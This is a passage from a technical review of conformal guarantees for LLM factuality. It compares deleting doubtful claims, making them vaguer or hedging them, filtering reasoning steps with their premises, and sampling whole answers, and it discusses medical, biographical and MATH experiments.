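The first term applies when the threshold is too low and lets a false claim through, and the second applies when it is higher than necessary. At an error rate of 10%, the penalty for a threshold that is too low is nine times the penalty for one that is too high by the same amount. At 37%, it is only 1.7 times as large, so the regression produces a lower threshold and the filter keeps more text.

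A changing probability is useful only if it is calibrated. When a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it should rain on 70% of the days with that forecast. For filtered answers, the corresponding property is

Pr(S | 1 − α(X) ∈ I, G) = E[1 − α(X) | 1 − α(X) ∈ I, G],

where S is the event that the answer is fully supported, I is a band of stated probabilities such as 60% to 65%, and G is a group of questions. In words, among similar questions, the answers with labels between 60% and 65% are fully supported between 60% and 65% of the time.

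This property depends on including the bands among the features in the fourth step. Without them, the method could label half its answers 90% and the other half 50% when all were right 70% of the time. The labels would be correct only on average. Cherian and colleagues produced this failure with artificial data. When their regression fitted only a constant, the stated probability had no relation to the true one, and adding α(X) as a feature largely corrected this.

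The method also needs separate data for learning the error rates. Standard conformal methods lose their guarantee if somebody chooses the level after looking at the calibration data, as *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out. E-values, which are non-negative random quantities that average at most 1, allow the level to depend on the data. *Backward Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses them in classification, where the operator limits the number of labels in a prediction set and the procedure then determines the probability. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) gives the resulting guarantee as a probability of at least 1 − E[α̃] that the set contains the truth, where α̃ is the error rate the procedure arrives at. This guarantee concerns the average error rate, so it does not ensure that cases labelled 63% are right 63% of the time, which is what someone reading a single label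 would assume.

### The medical and biographical experiments

Cherian and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions, allowing no false claims. They split the data at random 100 times, each time using 2,354 answers for calibration and 500 for testing. The stated probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85% and closely matched how often the filtered answers were fully supported. In every source dataset, most answers kept at least 70% of their claims. At a fixed 90% target, even the boosted scores had kept only 39% of claims on average.

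Cherian and colleagues chose to restrict the error rate α(X) to between 0.1 and 0.5, so the stated probability could not fall below 50%, however unreliable an answer was. When an answer needed an error rate above 50% to keep 70% of its claims, the filter kept less than 70% of them.

Better scores helped here too. With boosting, the method kept about as much text and could assign it higher probabilities. An operator can therefore improve the scores first, then lower the promised level only as far as still necessary. The earlier comparison by Noh and colleagues supports that order, although lowering the target in that comparison did not break the guarantee, because the guaranteed level was lower too.

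Biographies were harder. When Cherian and colleagues allowed no false claims, the stated probability was unlikely to exceed 50%. They therefore allowed up to three false claims and aimed to keep 80% of all claims. Under this weaker standard, the stated probabilities again matched the observed rates, and many biographies reached the maximum of 90%. A reader would need to know that 90% was the chance of at most three false claims, not of none.

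### Tolerating some false claims

The biography experiment relaxed the guarantee by lowering the probability and by changing what counts as success. The definition of success can be changed in several ways while the target level stays fixed.

If an answer has more errors than a fixed limit, allowing that number of errors always lowers the threshold the answer needs. With a limit of three, the filter only has to remove the false claim with the fourth-highest score and those below it. Cherian and colleagues suggest such a limit where errors do little harm or are hard to avoid, for example in a list of ten holiday ideas or of approved drugs that might also treat COVID. However, the limit does not depend on the answer's length, so a filter that showed any three claims from each biography would always meet a three-error limit, even if all three were false.

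Mohri and Hashimoto instead required a minimum fraction a of the retained claims to be true. The guarantee becomes

Pr(at least a fraction a of the retained claims is supported) ≥ 1 − α.

The researchers set a at 0.7 for biographies, 0.8 for mathematics problems and 0.9 for Google queries. The filter deleted fewer claims than before, but they described the gains as small.

Their definition of a safe threshold helps to explain why. The fraction of true claims must be high enough at that threshold and at every stricter one. If an answer's highest-scoring claim is false, a strict enough threshold keeps only that claim, and the fraction is zero. The answer then needs the same threshold as it did under the original guarantee. A false claim can stay only if at least three true claims score above it when a is 0.7, four when a is 0.8, and nine when a is 0.9. Answers with very high-scoring false claims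 push the threshold up, and those false claims often have few true claims above them.

A third version limits the average share of retained claims that are false. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, applied it to the medical answers that Cherian and colleagues had collected. Deleting more text can increase this share. An answer with nine true claims and one false one is 10% false, but removing five of the true claims makes it 20% false. Earlier methods assumed that stricter filtering never increases the loss.

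Prinster and colleagues start from the strictest threshold and lower it as long as the average share of false claims in the calibration answers, with an allowance for the unseen answer, stays within the limit. Their theorem allows the false share to exceed the limit by a small amount, which depends on how smoothly the loss changes with the threshold and how much the threshold moves when one calibration answer changes. Over 25 random splits, the false share stayed at or below every limit they tried. Their method kept at least as many true claims as the two alternatives they tested, and often many more.

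The versions treat the same two answers quite differently:

| Standard | 20 claims kept, one false | Three claims kept, all false |
|---|---|---|
| No false claims | fails | fails |
| At most three false claims | passes | passes |
| At least 90% of claims true | passes | fails |
| Average false share of at most 10% | adds 5% to the average | adds 100% to the average |

Percentages from different versions are therefore not comparable. *IntroConformal* (2026), a method for models that process images as well as text, guarantees that, on average, at least 83% of retained claims are factual. If an answer had ten claims and each had an independent 83% chance of being true, all ten would be true only about 16% of the time.

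Empty answers can still help a filter meet its limit. If an empty answer counts as 0% false and half the answers are empty, the others can average 20% false without pushing the overall average above a 10% limit.

### What a retention goal misses

Cherian and colleagues' retention goal is only approximate. Their method formally guarantees the probability attached to each answer, but not how much text it keeps. In the medical experiment, they set α(X) at the level that should be enough to meet the goal for 85% of answers with similar features, so they expected about 15% to miss it even before they capped the error rate at 50%. For biographies they used 75%, so they expected about a quarter to miss.

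The goal for how much to keep also counts false claims. If four of an answer's ten claims are false, any version that keeps seven must include at least one error, even if the scoring is perfect. The true probability that such a version is fully supported is zero, and the only way to raise it is to delete more text or allow some errors.

The goal also does not distinguish useful claims from useless ones. If each sentence of the shingles answer were one claim, a filter could delete the statement that people need the vaccine once in their lifetime and still keep 75% of the claims. Readers would still see the advice to consult a healthcare provider but would no longer learn how often the vaccine is required.

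Weak scores make the stated probability uninformative instead of the text. Suppose an answer has ten claims, one of them false, and the filter must keep seven. With perfect scores, the filter always removes the false claim. With random scores, it does so three times in ten, so a calibrated label would be 30%. If two claims are false, a filter with random scores removes both only about 7% of the time. Cherian and colleagues' 50% minimum prevents such labels, but only by letting the filter delete text again.

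The low label has an advantage over an empty answer because it comes with the text, so someone who has other sources can check the claims. It is also harder to mistake for a success than a 95% guarantee that the filter meets by showing nothing.

### Whether 63% is enough for a medical answer

A 63% label means that about 37 in 100 such answers contain at least one unsupported claim. Readers could easily mistake it for the probability that any one sentence is true, which is usually much higher. If an answer had ten independent claims, each with a 95.5% chance of being true, all ten would be true about 63% of the time. But the label doesn't show which claim is likely to be wrong. A patient who wants to know when to have the second dose learns only that the claim about timing is, on average across such answers, at least 63% likely to be supported.

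Cherian and colleagues' labelling method adds to the uncertainty. GPT-3.5 judged whether a reference answer supported each claim, and language models had written some of the reference answers. A claim that repeated an error in the reference could count as supported, and a correct claim that the reference left out could count as unsupported. The real rate of medical error could therefore be higher or lower than the rate calculated from these labels.

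The label also treats all errors alike. An unsupported remark about the prevalence of shingles counts as much as a wrong interval between doses. A nearly complete draft at 63% may be useful to a pharmacist who will verify it anyway, but it is much less useful to a patient who will act on it without checking. Noh and colleagues' demand for a fixed, strict guarantee is most persuasive in the patient's case.

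Prinster and colleagues similarly distinguish deciding whether to deploy a system from deciding whether to trust one of its outputs. An average guarantee suits the first decision better than the second. Level-adaptive labels help more with an individual answer because they are calibrated within bands and groups, but they still describe a collection of similar answers. A hospital could use them to estimate how many errors its patients would see, but not to tell whether a particular patient's answer contained an error.

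Cherian and colleagues suggest that an operator could also set a stricter error rate for high-stakes questions than for others. A hospital might require 90% for anything about doses and accept 63% for general information. This would protect patients better than a single retention goal, but the problem of near-empty answers would return for the questions with the strictest requirement. If the hospital put the shingles question in that category, it would need a better score than the count of supporting answers, because filtering by that count at 90% left almost nothing to show the patient.

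## The view that doubtful claims should be made vaguer, not deleted

The shingles answer gave the interval between the two doses as two to six months. If that claim scored too low for a 90% target, the filter would delete it and the patient would learn nothing about timing. A rewriter could instead write "the second dose comes some months after the first", which is more likely to be true, and the patient would still know to come back. This requires neither lowering the 90% target nor improving the claim score.

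*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) illustrates the idea with an error by Google's chatbot Bard. In February 2023, Bard claimed that the James Webb Space Telescope took the "very first pictures" of a planet outside our solar system. Astronomers had taken such pictures nearly two decades earlier, and Google's parent company lost roughly $100 billion in market value as the error drew attention. The vaguer claim that the telescope has taken pictures of planets outside our solar system would have been true, and it would have told readers more than deleting the claim.

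### A chain of answers

Mohri and Hashimoto's theory allows vaguer answers, but in their experiments they only deleted claims. A vaguer answer has a larger set of statements that imply it, so that set is more likely to contain the reference.

Their first figure arranges possible answers about Lincoln's birthplace in a series, in which the answer labelled y₂ is the first whose set contains the reference, a farm in Kentucky. A chain of this form could start from the wrong answer that Lincoln was born in Springfield, Illinois, where he later practised law:

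| Answer | Statements that imply it | Does the set contain the reference? |
|---|---|---|
| y₀: Springfield, Illinois | any birthplace in Springfield | no |
| y₁: Illinois | any birthplace in Illinois | no |
| y₂: the United States | any birthplace in the country | yes |
| y₃: no answer | every statement | yes |

A filter that can only delete claims is limited to the first row and the last. A rewriter can also use the rows in between, one of which is both correct and informative here.

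Mohri and Hashimoto call this gradual retreat "back-off". Their proof does not require each answer to follow from the one before, a condition that would be hard to enforce on a language model. Suppose the third answer in a chain is correct, the fourth is wrong, and all answers from the fifth onwards are correct. Calibration records the fifth as the first safe answer, because a threshold counts as safe only if every stricter threshold is safe too.

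### What a vaguer claim is worth

Information theory gives a way to compare the steps in such a chain. Suppose somebody was born between 1900 and 1999, with all 100 years equally likely. A claim that leaves m of those years possible provides log₂(100/m) bits of information. Each additional bit halves the number of possible years.

| What the reader sees | Years still possible | Information |
|---|---|---|
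| "born in 1962" | 1 | 6.6 bits |
| "born in the 1960s" | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| "born between 1900 and 1999" | 100 | 0 bits |
| nothing | 100 | 0 bits |

Suppose the year a model gives has a 50% chance of being right, and the decade an 85% chance. At an 80% target, a filter would delete the year and provide no information, while a rewriter could give the decade instead and provide 3.3 bits. At a 95% target, the decade is also too risky and only the full range of years is safe, so the rewriter would produce a true sentence that provides no information.

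### Conformal Linguistic Calibration

Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) turned this idea into a working method in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*. They applied it to short factual questions, where the answer is a single claim and deleting it leaves no answer at all. The method has five steps.

1. Ask the model the same question many times. They collected 100 answers per question from Llama 3 8B, a small open model.
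2. Group the answers that mean the same thing, such as "New York" and "NYC", and count how many of the 100 fall into each group. In one check, 100 answers contained about 24 distinct ones on average.
3. Build nested sets. The first set contains only the most frequent answer, and each later set adds the answers closest to those already included.
4. For each set, have a language model write a claim that is true of every answer in the set and false of the sampled answers outside it.
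5. Use calibration questions to choose a number λ between 1 and 100. For each new question, give the claim that describes the smallest set containing at least λ of the 100 sampled answers.

For example, the model might name Los Angeles, New York and Chicago as the largest city in the United States. A set containing only Los Angeles and New York could lead to the claim that the largest city is coastal.

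In the third step, closeness matters more than frequency. If asked repeatedly when Brexit happened, a model might answer 2020 most often, 2016 sometimes and 2019 a few times. Jiang and colleagues would add 2019 first, although 2016 is more frequent, because a set of neighbouring years is easier to describe. They used a language model to judge closeness because standard numerical similarity measures were often wrong about distances in space and time.

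GPT-4o wrote the claims in the fourth step, but it tended to ignore answers it could identify as false. Jiang and colleagues therefore presented each set of answers as the belief of a person who did not know the exact answer, and asked for a vaguer summary of that belief. One of them checked about 50 summaries by hand and reported that the claims covered about nine in ten of the answers in the set (a recall of 0.91), but that about a fifth of the answers they covered were outside it (a precision of 0.81).

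How vague each claim becomes depends on λ and on the question. With a λ of 60, the original answer stays unchanged if 70 of the 100 answers agree, but if the most frequent answer came up only 12 times, the claim has to cover many others.

To choose λ, Jiang and colleagues used a procedure called Learn-Then-Test. For each candidate λ, it tests the hypothesis that the error rate is above the allowed rate α, and accepts only those values for which the calibration data reject this hypothesis. The resulting guarantee is

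Pr(error rate at the chosen λ ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the accepted risk of an unlucky calibration set. Ordinary claim filtering only promises the target on average across calibration sets, so this is a stronger form of guarantee. The procedure also works if some wider claims turn out to be wrong more often than narrower ones, which can happen because nothing forces GPT-4o to write claims that follow from one another.

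However, the method cannot reach every target. The widest set contains only the answers the model gave in 100 attempts, so even the vaguest claim may be false if the truth is not among them. A filter that deletes claims can always return an empty answer, but Conformal Linguistic Calibration gives up that option so that it always makes some claim about the question.

### Results on short questions

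Jiang and colleagues tested the method on Natural Questions and SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4. They published the results as curves, without exact values. As λ rose, the share of correct claims from Llama 3 8B increased within a range of roughly 10% to 50% on SimpleQA and 30% to 70% on Natural Questions. On both datasets, the share stayed within the guaranteed region and close to its lower edge, so the claims were not much vaguer than the target required.

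In one example, the model wrongly gave Kyiv as the birthplace of Pepi Litman. The first rewrite, which placed it in central or eastern Ukraine, was also wrong. The grader accepted the next rewrite, which described the birthplace only as a major cultural and historical centre of Ukraine. Deleting the claim would have removed the country as well as the city.

The guarantees on SimpleQA were modest. In an earlier draft of the paper, Jiang and colleagues set allowed error rates between 55% and 95%, so the guaranteed share of correct claims was between 5% and 45%. They point out that the small model could be correct more often than GPT-4o, which scored 38.2% on the same benchmark. But the small model did this by giving vaguer answers, while GPT-4o's score was for exact ones.

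They measured specificity as the negative logarithm of a claim's probability given the question, so more predictable claims score lower. They replaced people's names with a placeholder to keep the scoring model from using information about them learned in training. The average score fell steadily as λ rose, on a scale from about 4 to 7. When they simply told Llama to make its answers vaguer, the score did not fall gradually, and the rewrites often became uninformative. According to the draft, the model kept replacing names with "someone" or "something".

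For comparison, they had the same model stay silent whenever its most frequent answer came up too rarely. They matched silence on a given percentage of questions with claims that covered the same percentage of the sampled answers. On SimpleQA, the rewritten claims were correct much more often than the answers the model still gave when it could stay silent. On Natural Questions, more silence did not steadily improve accuracy. The comparison is rough, because refusing 60% of questions and covering 60% of sampled answers are different kinds of loss, but it shows that vagueness helped where the model was rarely sure of anything.

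### Training a model to rewrite claims

Sampling 100 answers and describing several sets for each question takes a lot of computation, so Jiang and colleagues used the results to train Llama 3 8B to rewrite claims directly. They trained it on 2,042 examples from SimpleQA and 1,728 from Natural Questions. Each example contained a claim, a phrase such as "are somewhat confident", and the rewrite that the full method had produced at the corresponding λ. They also trained two versions to prefer these rewrites over ones that were too vague or too specific.

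They then tested the models on claims from biographies, which were not in the training data. All versions increased the share of supported claims. The untrained model did not consistently adjust its rewrites to the requested level of confidence, while the trained ones followed it more closely. Some of their rewrites were better than others:

| Original claim | Rewritten until "somewhat confident" | Rewritten until "confident" |
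|---|---|---|
| The United States was founded on July 4th, 1776. | unchanged | unchanged |
| Kadegaon is located in the Kolhapur district. | unchanged | It is in a district of Maharashtra, India. |
| Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994. | He was born in 1994. | He was born on a day that is not a common birthdate. |
| Carl Rackemann played 10 One-Day Internationals. | The number could be anything from 0 to 143. | The number is a positive integer. |

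The Kadegaon claim still gives the right state even if the model has confused two of its districts. The last rewrite of Díaz's birth date replaces the year with something meaningless.

The guarantee does not carry over to the trained rewriter, because calibration used claims that the full method produced for short questions, and the trained model produces different text about different subjects. An operator who wanted a guarantee would have to calibrate on the trained model's own output.

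### Abstraction compared with deletion

Goren and colleagues make the most direct comparison with deletion, using long answers. Their method splits an answer into claims and asks the model to rate its confidence in each from 0 to 100. For every claim below a chosen threshold, the model writes a chain of more general versions, such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, Poland", "in Poland" and "in Europe", and rates its confidence in each. The method keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold and deletes the claim if none does. The model then merges the remaining claims into prose.

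They measured how much information survived by estimating how many people or things a claim could apply to. Wikidata, a public database, lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London. The information in "born in London" is then

1 − log(20,313)/log(12,352,844) ≈ 0.39.

"Born in England" applies to 135,340 people and scores 0.28. On the same scale, the exact year in the earlier example would score 1, the decade 0.5 and the full century 0.

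Goren and colleagues used the same confidence scores to compare abstraction with deletion on 183 biographies and 76 questions from LongFact, which covers many subjects. They varied the confidence threshold, plotted the share of unsupported claims against the share of information retained, and measured the area under the curve. A smaller area means fewer errors for the same amount of information.

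| Model | Biographies, deletion | Biographies, abstraction | LongFact, deletion | LongFact, abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 14.0 | 12.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 36.4 | 29.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 32.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 47.0 | 40.3 | 15.8 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 45.9 | 41.1 | 30.3 | 27.3 |

Abstraction did better in all ten comparisons, reducing the area by an average of 21% for biographies and 13% for LongFact. The information scores behind these figures are noisy. When an AI agent with web access estimated the same quantities for 500 claims, its scores differed from the Wikidata scores by an average of 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the two sets of scores had similar averages, and noise is unlikely to explain an advantage in all ten comparisons.

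The benefit of abstraction also appears not to depend on how good the claim scores are. Goren and colleagues repeated the test on gpt-oss-120b's biographies with a weaker score, based on the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Both methods did worse, but abstraction reduced the area by 27%, compared with 26% under the original score. An operator could therefore both improve the scores and use abstraction.

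A simpler method let the model freely soften or remove details from each doubtful claim. The ordered chains reduced the area by 7% and 8% compared with this method, but they did no better for gpt-oss-120b's biographies. An operator might therefore get much of the benefit without building chains.

These results concern the share of unsupported claims, not the share of fully supported answers. The biographies contained about 50 claims on average, so even a 5% share would mean two or three unsupported claims in each. Goren and colleagues also propose a way to choose the threshold for a target error rate, but their proof assumes that claims pooled from many answers are exchangeable with a new claim. That assumption is doubtful because claims within one biography are often right or wrong together. Still, the average error rate in their tests stayed close to the target.

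An operator could still get the whole-answer guarantee by applying Mohri and Hashimoto's calibration to the rewritten claims. Neither Goren and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tested this on long answers, so it is unclear how vague the claims would have to become to meet a 90% or 95% target.

### Vague claims that meet the target

Strict thresholds can make an abstracted answer nearly as empty as a deleted one. When gpt-oss-20b wrote a biography of the film director George Cukor, 70% of its claims were unsupported. A threshold of 75 reduced this to 38% and kept 68% of the information. A threshold of 98 reduced it to 17% but kept only 18% of the information. The shortest version still placed Cukor's birth in the 1890s, which is useful if only the day or month was in doubt, but it described him at the end of his life as "an older adult".

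The same method reduced a forecast about social media in 2035 to one sentence saying that users will meet online and interact with software systems created by technology. A reader learns almost nothing from this sentence but could hardly call it wrong.

Such sentences count towards the non-empty rate, as would the bare claim that Donovan Mitchell is a person. They also count towards claim retention, so a rewriter that made every claim this vague would score 100% on both measures. A filter that deleted the same claims would have a non-empty rate of zero, so vague answers are harder to detect than empty ones unless someone also measures specificity.

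The grading rules in Jiang and colleagues' experiments counted some uninformative answers as correct. The grader had to accept "Something" when the correct answer was "Lion", and "Somebody wrote it" when the question was who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. "I don't know" went into a separate category for questions the model had not attempted, although the reader learns as little from it as from the other two replies.

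Both methods include some protection against empty claims. Jiang and colleagues require each claim to exclude the sampled answers outside its set, which rules out "something" unless the set contains all 100 answers. Goren and colleagues tell the model to end a chain before it becomes trivial and to omit uninformative statements from the final text, so the vaguest claims are still deleted. AI judges in their study preferred the abstracted answers overall, by 58 to 21 with 21 ties, but for GPT-5.2 they preferred the original answers by 12 to 3.

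Abstraction helps most when the error is close to the truth. Dates and places have natural levels of generality, so a date with the wrong day can be shortened to the correct year. Invented facts often have no useful general version. Cukor's biography credited him with *The King's Speech*, which another director made in 2010. Abstraction could save at most the claim that he directed a film, which the biography already said.

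### Hedging with "may" and hedging with a number

A rewriter can also weaken a claim by leaving its details in place and adding "may" or "possibly". In the logic that Jiang and colleagues use, "possibly c" means that it is not necessarily false that c:

◇c = ¬□¬c.

"She may have been born in 1962" is therefore true if she was born that year in at least one situation that fits the speaker's information. If a birth certificate later gives the year as 1935, the plain claim "She was born in 1962" was wrong, but the speaker can reasonably say that 1962 had been possible at the time. A speaker could say the same of each of the 100 years in the earlier example, and all 100 statements could be true together. On this strict reading, the sentence gives no information about which year is correct.

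In conversation, people usually take "may" to mean that something is reasonably likely, but the word leaves open how likely. In their earlier draft, Jiang and colleagues raise the same objection to "likely" and "I guess". This is one of their reasons for preferring less specific claims such as "a coastal city", which a reader can check against a map.

A stated probability can be tested by counting how many claims are true, whereas "may" is compatible with any count. Suppose a system labels 100 claims about birth years "60% likely". If the label is accurate and the claims are independent, about 60 should be true, and the chance of 40 or fewer being true is less than one in 10,000. A user who found only 40 true claims would have good reason to reject the label.

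An accurate probability also carries information. If 1962 has a 60% chance and the other 99 years share the remaining 40% equally, the reader gains 3.0 bits, nearly as much as from knowing the decade for certain. But the probability has to match how often such claims are true. As Jiang and colleagues note, "I think there is an 80% chance" might describe only how sure the model is. The labels in Cherian and colleagues' level-adaptive method are usable hedges because they are calibrated against observed results.

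If the checker accepts any hedged claim that is not impossible, a rewriter could satisfy the guarantee at every target level by adding "may" to every sentence. Jiang and colleagues prevented this by having their grader reject a hedged answer if the answer inside the hedge contradicts the reference. For example, "It may be the case that Obama's child is named James" counts as wrong. The grader still accepted extremely general answers.

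Some outputs have both weaknesses. A user asked gpt-oss-120b why a friend had not replied for three days after an argument, and the original answer suggested that the friend might be upset, overwhelmed or busy. Goren and colleagues' method replaced this with the vaguer claim that the friend "may be experiencing an emotion".

### Errors that rewriting can add

Unlike deletion, rewriting a claim can produce a new false claim. The main protection is to require that each more general version follow logically from the one before it. As long as this holds, rewriting cannot turn a true claim into a false one.

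Goren and colleagues checked 582 steps from 150 chains by hand and judged 96.2% of the steps valid. In 2.6%, a different part of the claim had changed, so it was unclear whether the new version followed from the old one. In the remaining 1.2%, the new version did not follow. The average chain had about four steps, so if these faults occurred independently, about one chain in seven would contain at least one.

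Jiang and colleagues' trained rewriter broke the rule more visibly. One original claim was that Tim Whitnall was born on May 12, 1954. When required to produce a high-confidence version, the rewriter wrote that no information about his birth date was available. This does not follow from the original claim, because it could be false even if the date was right. It also replaces the model's uncertainty with a claim about what information exists.

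Calibration can account for mistakes in rewriting if people or models check the rewritten claims in the calibration answers. A false rewrite then counts as an error and leads to a stricter setting. If they check only the original claims, the guarantee does not cover errors that the rewriter adds.

The final merging step can also make an answer misleading. An answer about the Ice Bucket Challenge, a charity campaign, originally said that the campaign raised $115 million in eight weeks and an additional $2.8 million during the 2010s. The stricter version left out the $115 million and mentioned only the $2.8 million raised in the 2010s. Readers could easily mistake the smaller sum for the total.

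Goren and colleagues used AI judges to compare 500 merged answers with the claims that had gone into them. The judges found that the merging model had omitted 2.1% of the claims and distorted 46 of them (0.19%). If each distortion were in a different answer, about 9% of the answers would contain one. A distortion does not always make a claim false, but a 95% target allows errors in only 5% of answers. An operator would therefore need to check the merged text as well as the separate claims.

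## The view that the answer should be generated differently, not cut afterwards

Deleting doubtful claims and making them vaguer both start from an answer the model has already written. If that answer is wrong, neither method can supply the right one, even when the model would have produced it on a second attempt. Some researchers therefore want to build the guarantee into how a system generates its answer.

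Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* that removing individual claims leaves text that is incoherent, or that the model would hardly ever have written itself. A second model can join the fragments into smooth prose, but it may invent new claims, and smoothing does not restore an answer that the filter has cut too heavily.

Filtering does the most damage when claims depend on each other. Removing one line may make a proof useless, while a biography still works without a sentence about an award. Rubin-Toles and colleagues kept the filter but changed it to account for the structure of an argument. Emmenegger and colleagues replaced the filter with a rule for choosing among complete answers.

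### Keeping each step with its premises

Rubin-Toles and colleagues call a solution coherently factual if a reader can deduce each claim from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. Under this standard, a true claim fails if its premise is missing.

The filter requires a dependency graph showing which claims rely on which others. GPT-4o produces the graph from the list of claims, with an arrow from each claim to the claims that rely on it. A claim's ancestors are all the claims it relies on, directly or through other claims.

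1. Score each claim by how many of five alternative solutions support it.
2. For each possible threshold, delete the claims that score too low, then go through the rest in order and delete any claim that has lost an ancestor.
3. For each calibration solution, find the lowest threshold from which every stricter threshold leaves a coherently factual remainder.
4. Rank these values and choose the threshold as in ordinary claim filtering.

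An empty remainder counts as coherently factual, so this filter can also meet its target by deleting everything.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues found that running the ordinary filter first and deleting the orphaned claims afterwards often overshot the target, because the calibration did not account for the second round of deletions. At the same target, this method kept less text than filtering with the graph from the start.

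They tested the method on GPT-4's solutions to problems from MATH. When 90% of the filtered solutions were coherently factual, the filter kept close to 80% of the claims, and at 85% it kept nearly 90%. The ordinary filter of Mohri and Hashimoto missed its targets under this stricter standard. Retention was high partly because GPT-4 made few errors to begin with. In a related test, 28% of its unfiltered solutions contained an error.

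### Correct steps without a conclusion

One problem was to find the smallest real number x at which the function √((x − 3)² − (x − 8)²) is defined. The coherent filter kept four correct steps. These show that the expression under the root must not be negative, so (x − 3)² − (x − 8)² ≥ 0, which factorises and then simplifies to (2x − 11)(5) ≥ 0. The filtered solution ended there, one line before the answer, 11/2. The ordinary filter kept the answer but deleted the simplified inequality that leads to it.

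A student could finish the coherent version in seconds, but a program that takes its answer from the last line would find none. At a 90% target, only 64% of the error-free outputs contained a correct final answer, the same share as with the ordinary filter. Keeping the premises made solutions easier to follow but no more complete.

Rubin-Toles and colleagues tested legibility, or how easy the outputs were to follow. They took pairs of non-empty outputs, one from each filter, that either both contained a false claim or both contained none, and had a language model judge whether each output had an error. When GPT-4o judged GPT-4's solutions, false alarms made up 17% of verdicts on the coherent outputs and 32% on the ordinary ones. Missed errors made up 2% and 5%. The coherent outputs also did better with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, and when Llama had written the solutions. No people took part,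 so the test shows only that other models can check the coherent outputs more reliably.

The steps left after filtering can also serve as a starting point. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave them back to the model with the original question and asked it to complete the solution. The table shows how many of the completed solutions contained an error, compared with 28% of the originals.

| Target level of the filter | Completed from coherent steps | Completed from the ordinary filter's steps |
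|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 26% |
| 90% | 10.9% | 16.6% |
| 85% | 14% | 18.8% |

This kind of repair restores what the filter removed, and it works much better when the surviving steps make sense. However, the guarantee covers only the steps that the filter kept, not the text the model adds. At the 95% target, the completed solutions had twice the error rate the operator asked for.

### How one low score can delete a whole solution

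Keeping a step only if its premises are also kept makes the filter more sensitive to low scores. Suppose a solution has ten steps, each relying on the one before, and each has an independent 80% chance of scoring above the threshold. The ordinary filter keeps eight steps on average, while the coherent filter keeps only those before the first low score, an average of 3.6.

Hittesdorf, Salzetta and Cheng (2026), in *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality*, describe an extreme case in which the coherent filter, at a 94% target, deleted all 12 correct steps of a solution to a MATH problem. GPT-5 mini had used Vieta's formulas, which relate the roots of a polynomial to its coefficients. The model seldom chose that method when asked again, so few of the alternative solutions supported the key steps, and some of those steps scored zero.

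They addressed this by learning the score, as Cherian and colleagues had done for ordinary filtering, but included the dependency graph in the training. The learned rule combines up to 30 features, including a claim's position, its connections in the graph and whether it follows from its ancestors. It kept nine of the 12 steps.

Across 202 problems, the solutions averaged 7.3 claims, and 81% of the solutions were entirely correct. At a 97% target, the learned score kept 1.76 claims per problem, more than twice the original score's 0.73 but only about a quarter of the total. The share of coherently factual outputs was within half a percentage point of the target. At targets of 98% and above, even the learned score kept no claims, which Hittesdorf and colleagues attribute to having too few calibration solutions with errors.

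*Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) also reports heavy losses from the coherent filter, which kept 17% of claims on average on a set of general-knowledge questions and left many answers empty. The paper's own method works during generation. After each new step, a trained model rates the risk of the whole partial solution, with a penalty for length that is meant to ensure the rating can only rise. Generation stops when the rating crosses a calibrated threshold, and the system returns the last version below it.

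At a 90% target, the stopped solutions contained 35% of the steps on MATH, 27% on GSM8K (a set of school arithmetic problems), and 25% on the general-knowledge questions. Since a conclusion normally comes last, most of these fragments would lack one. Results improved when the model instead used the risk rating to decide where to rethink. On GSM8K with Llama 3.1 8B, filtering after generation made 70% of correct answers wrong and corrected 12% of wrong ones. Intervening during generation made 16% of correct answers wrong and corrected 43% of wrong ones, with slightly less computation. Wang and colleagues judged correctness against reference answers obtained by randomised rethinking, so these rates are less reliable than rates based on official solutions would be.

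### Drawing complete answers from a high-scoring region

Emmenegger and colleagues leave each answer whole. A language model can give many answers to the same question, with different probabilities. Their method restricts the model to answers whose claims score well together, and keeps the relative probabilities of those answers unchanged. In statistical terms, the model's original distribution over answers is the prior, and the restricted distribution is the posterior.

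The score of a claim, sᵢ, estimates the chance that the claim is correct, assuming that all earlier claims in the answer are. Like MACI, the method multiplies the claim scores, but it then accepts or rejects the answer as a whole. An answer with score S is admissible if

S = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K ≥ τ,

where K is the number of claims and τ comes from calibration.

For some questions, no answer may reach the threshold. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore add an explicit abstention to the model's possible answers and give it probability β before any selection. The abstention always passes and counts as error-free. They set β to 0.1 and ran the procedure in four steps.

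1. Draw 20 answers to each calibration question, score their claims and check each answer for errors.
2. For each candidate τ, calculate the chance of showing a wrong answer to each question. If a is the share of the 20 answers that pass and w is the share that pass but contain an error, this chance is (1 − β)w / (β + (1 − β)a).
3. Choose the lowest τ at which the average of these chances, counting the unseen question as a certain error, is at most α.
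4. For a new question, draw 20 answers, discard those below τ, and pick at random between the remaining answers and the abstention, according to their weights.

A stricter threshold can raise the chance in the second step by discarding a correct answer and keeping a wrong one. To keep the proof valid, the calibration replaces each chance with its highest value at that threshold or any stricter one.

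The resulting guarantee is that the user sees an answer with a false claim with probability at most α, averaged over questions. The weights determine how often the system stays silent:

| Answers out of 20 that pass | Chance that the system abstains |
|---|---|
| 20 | 10% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 5 | 31% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 0 | 100% |

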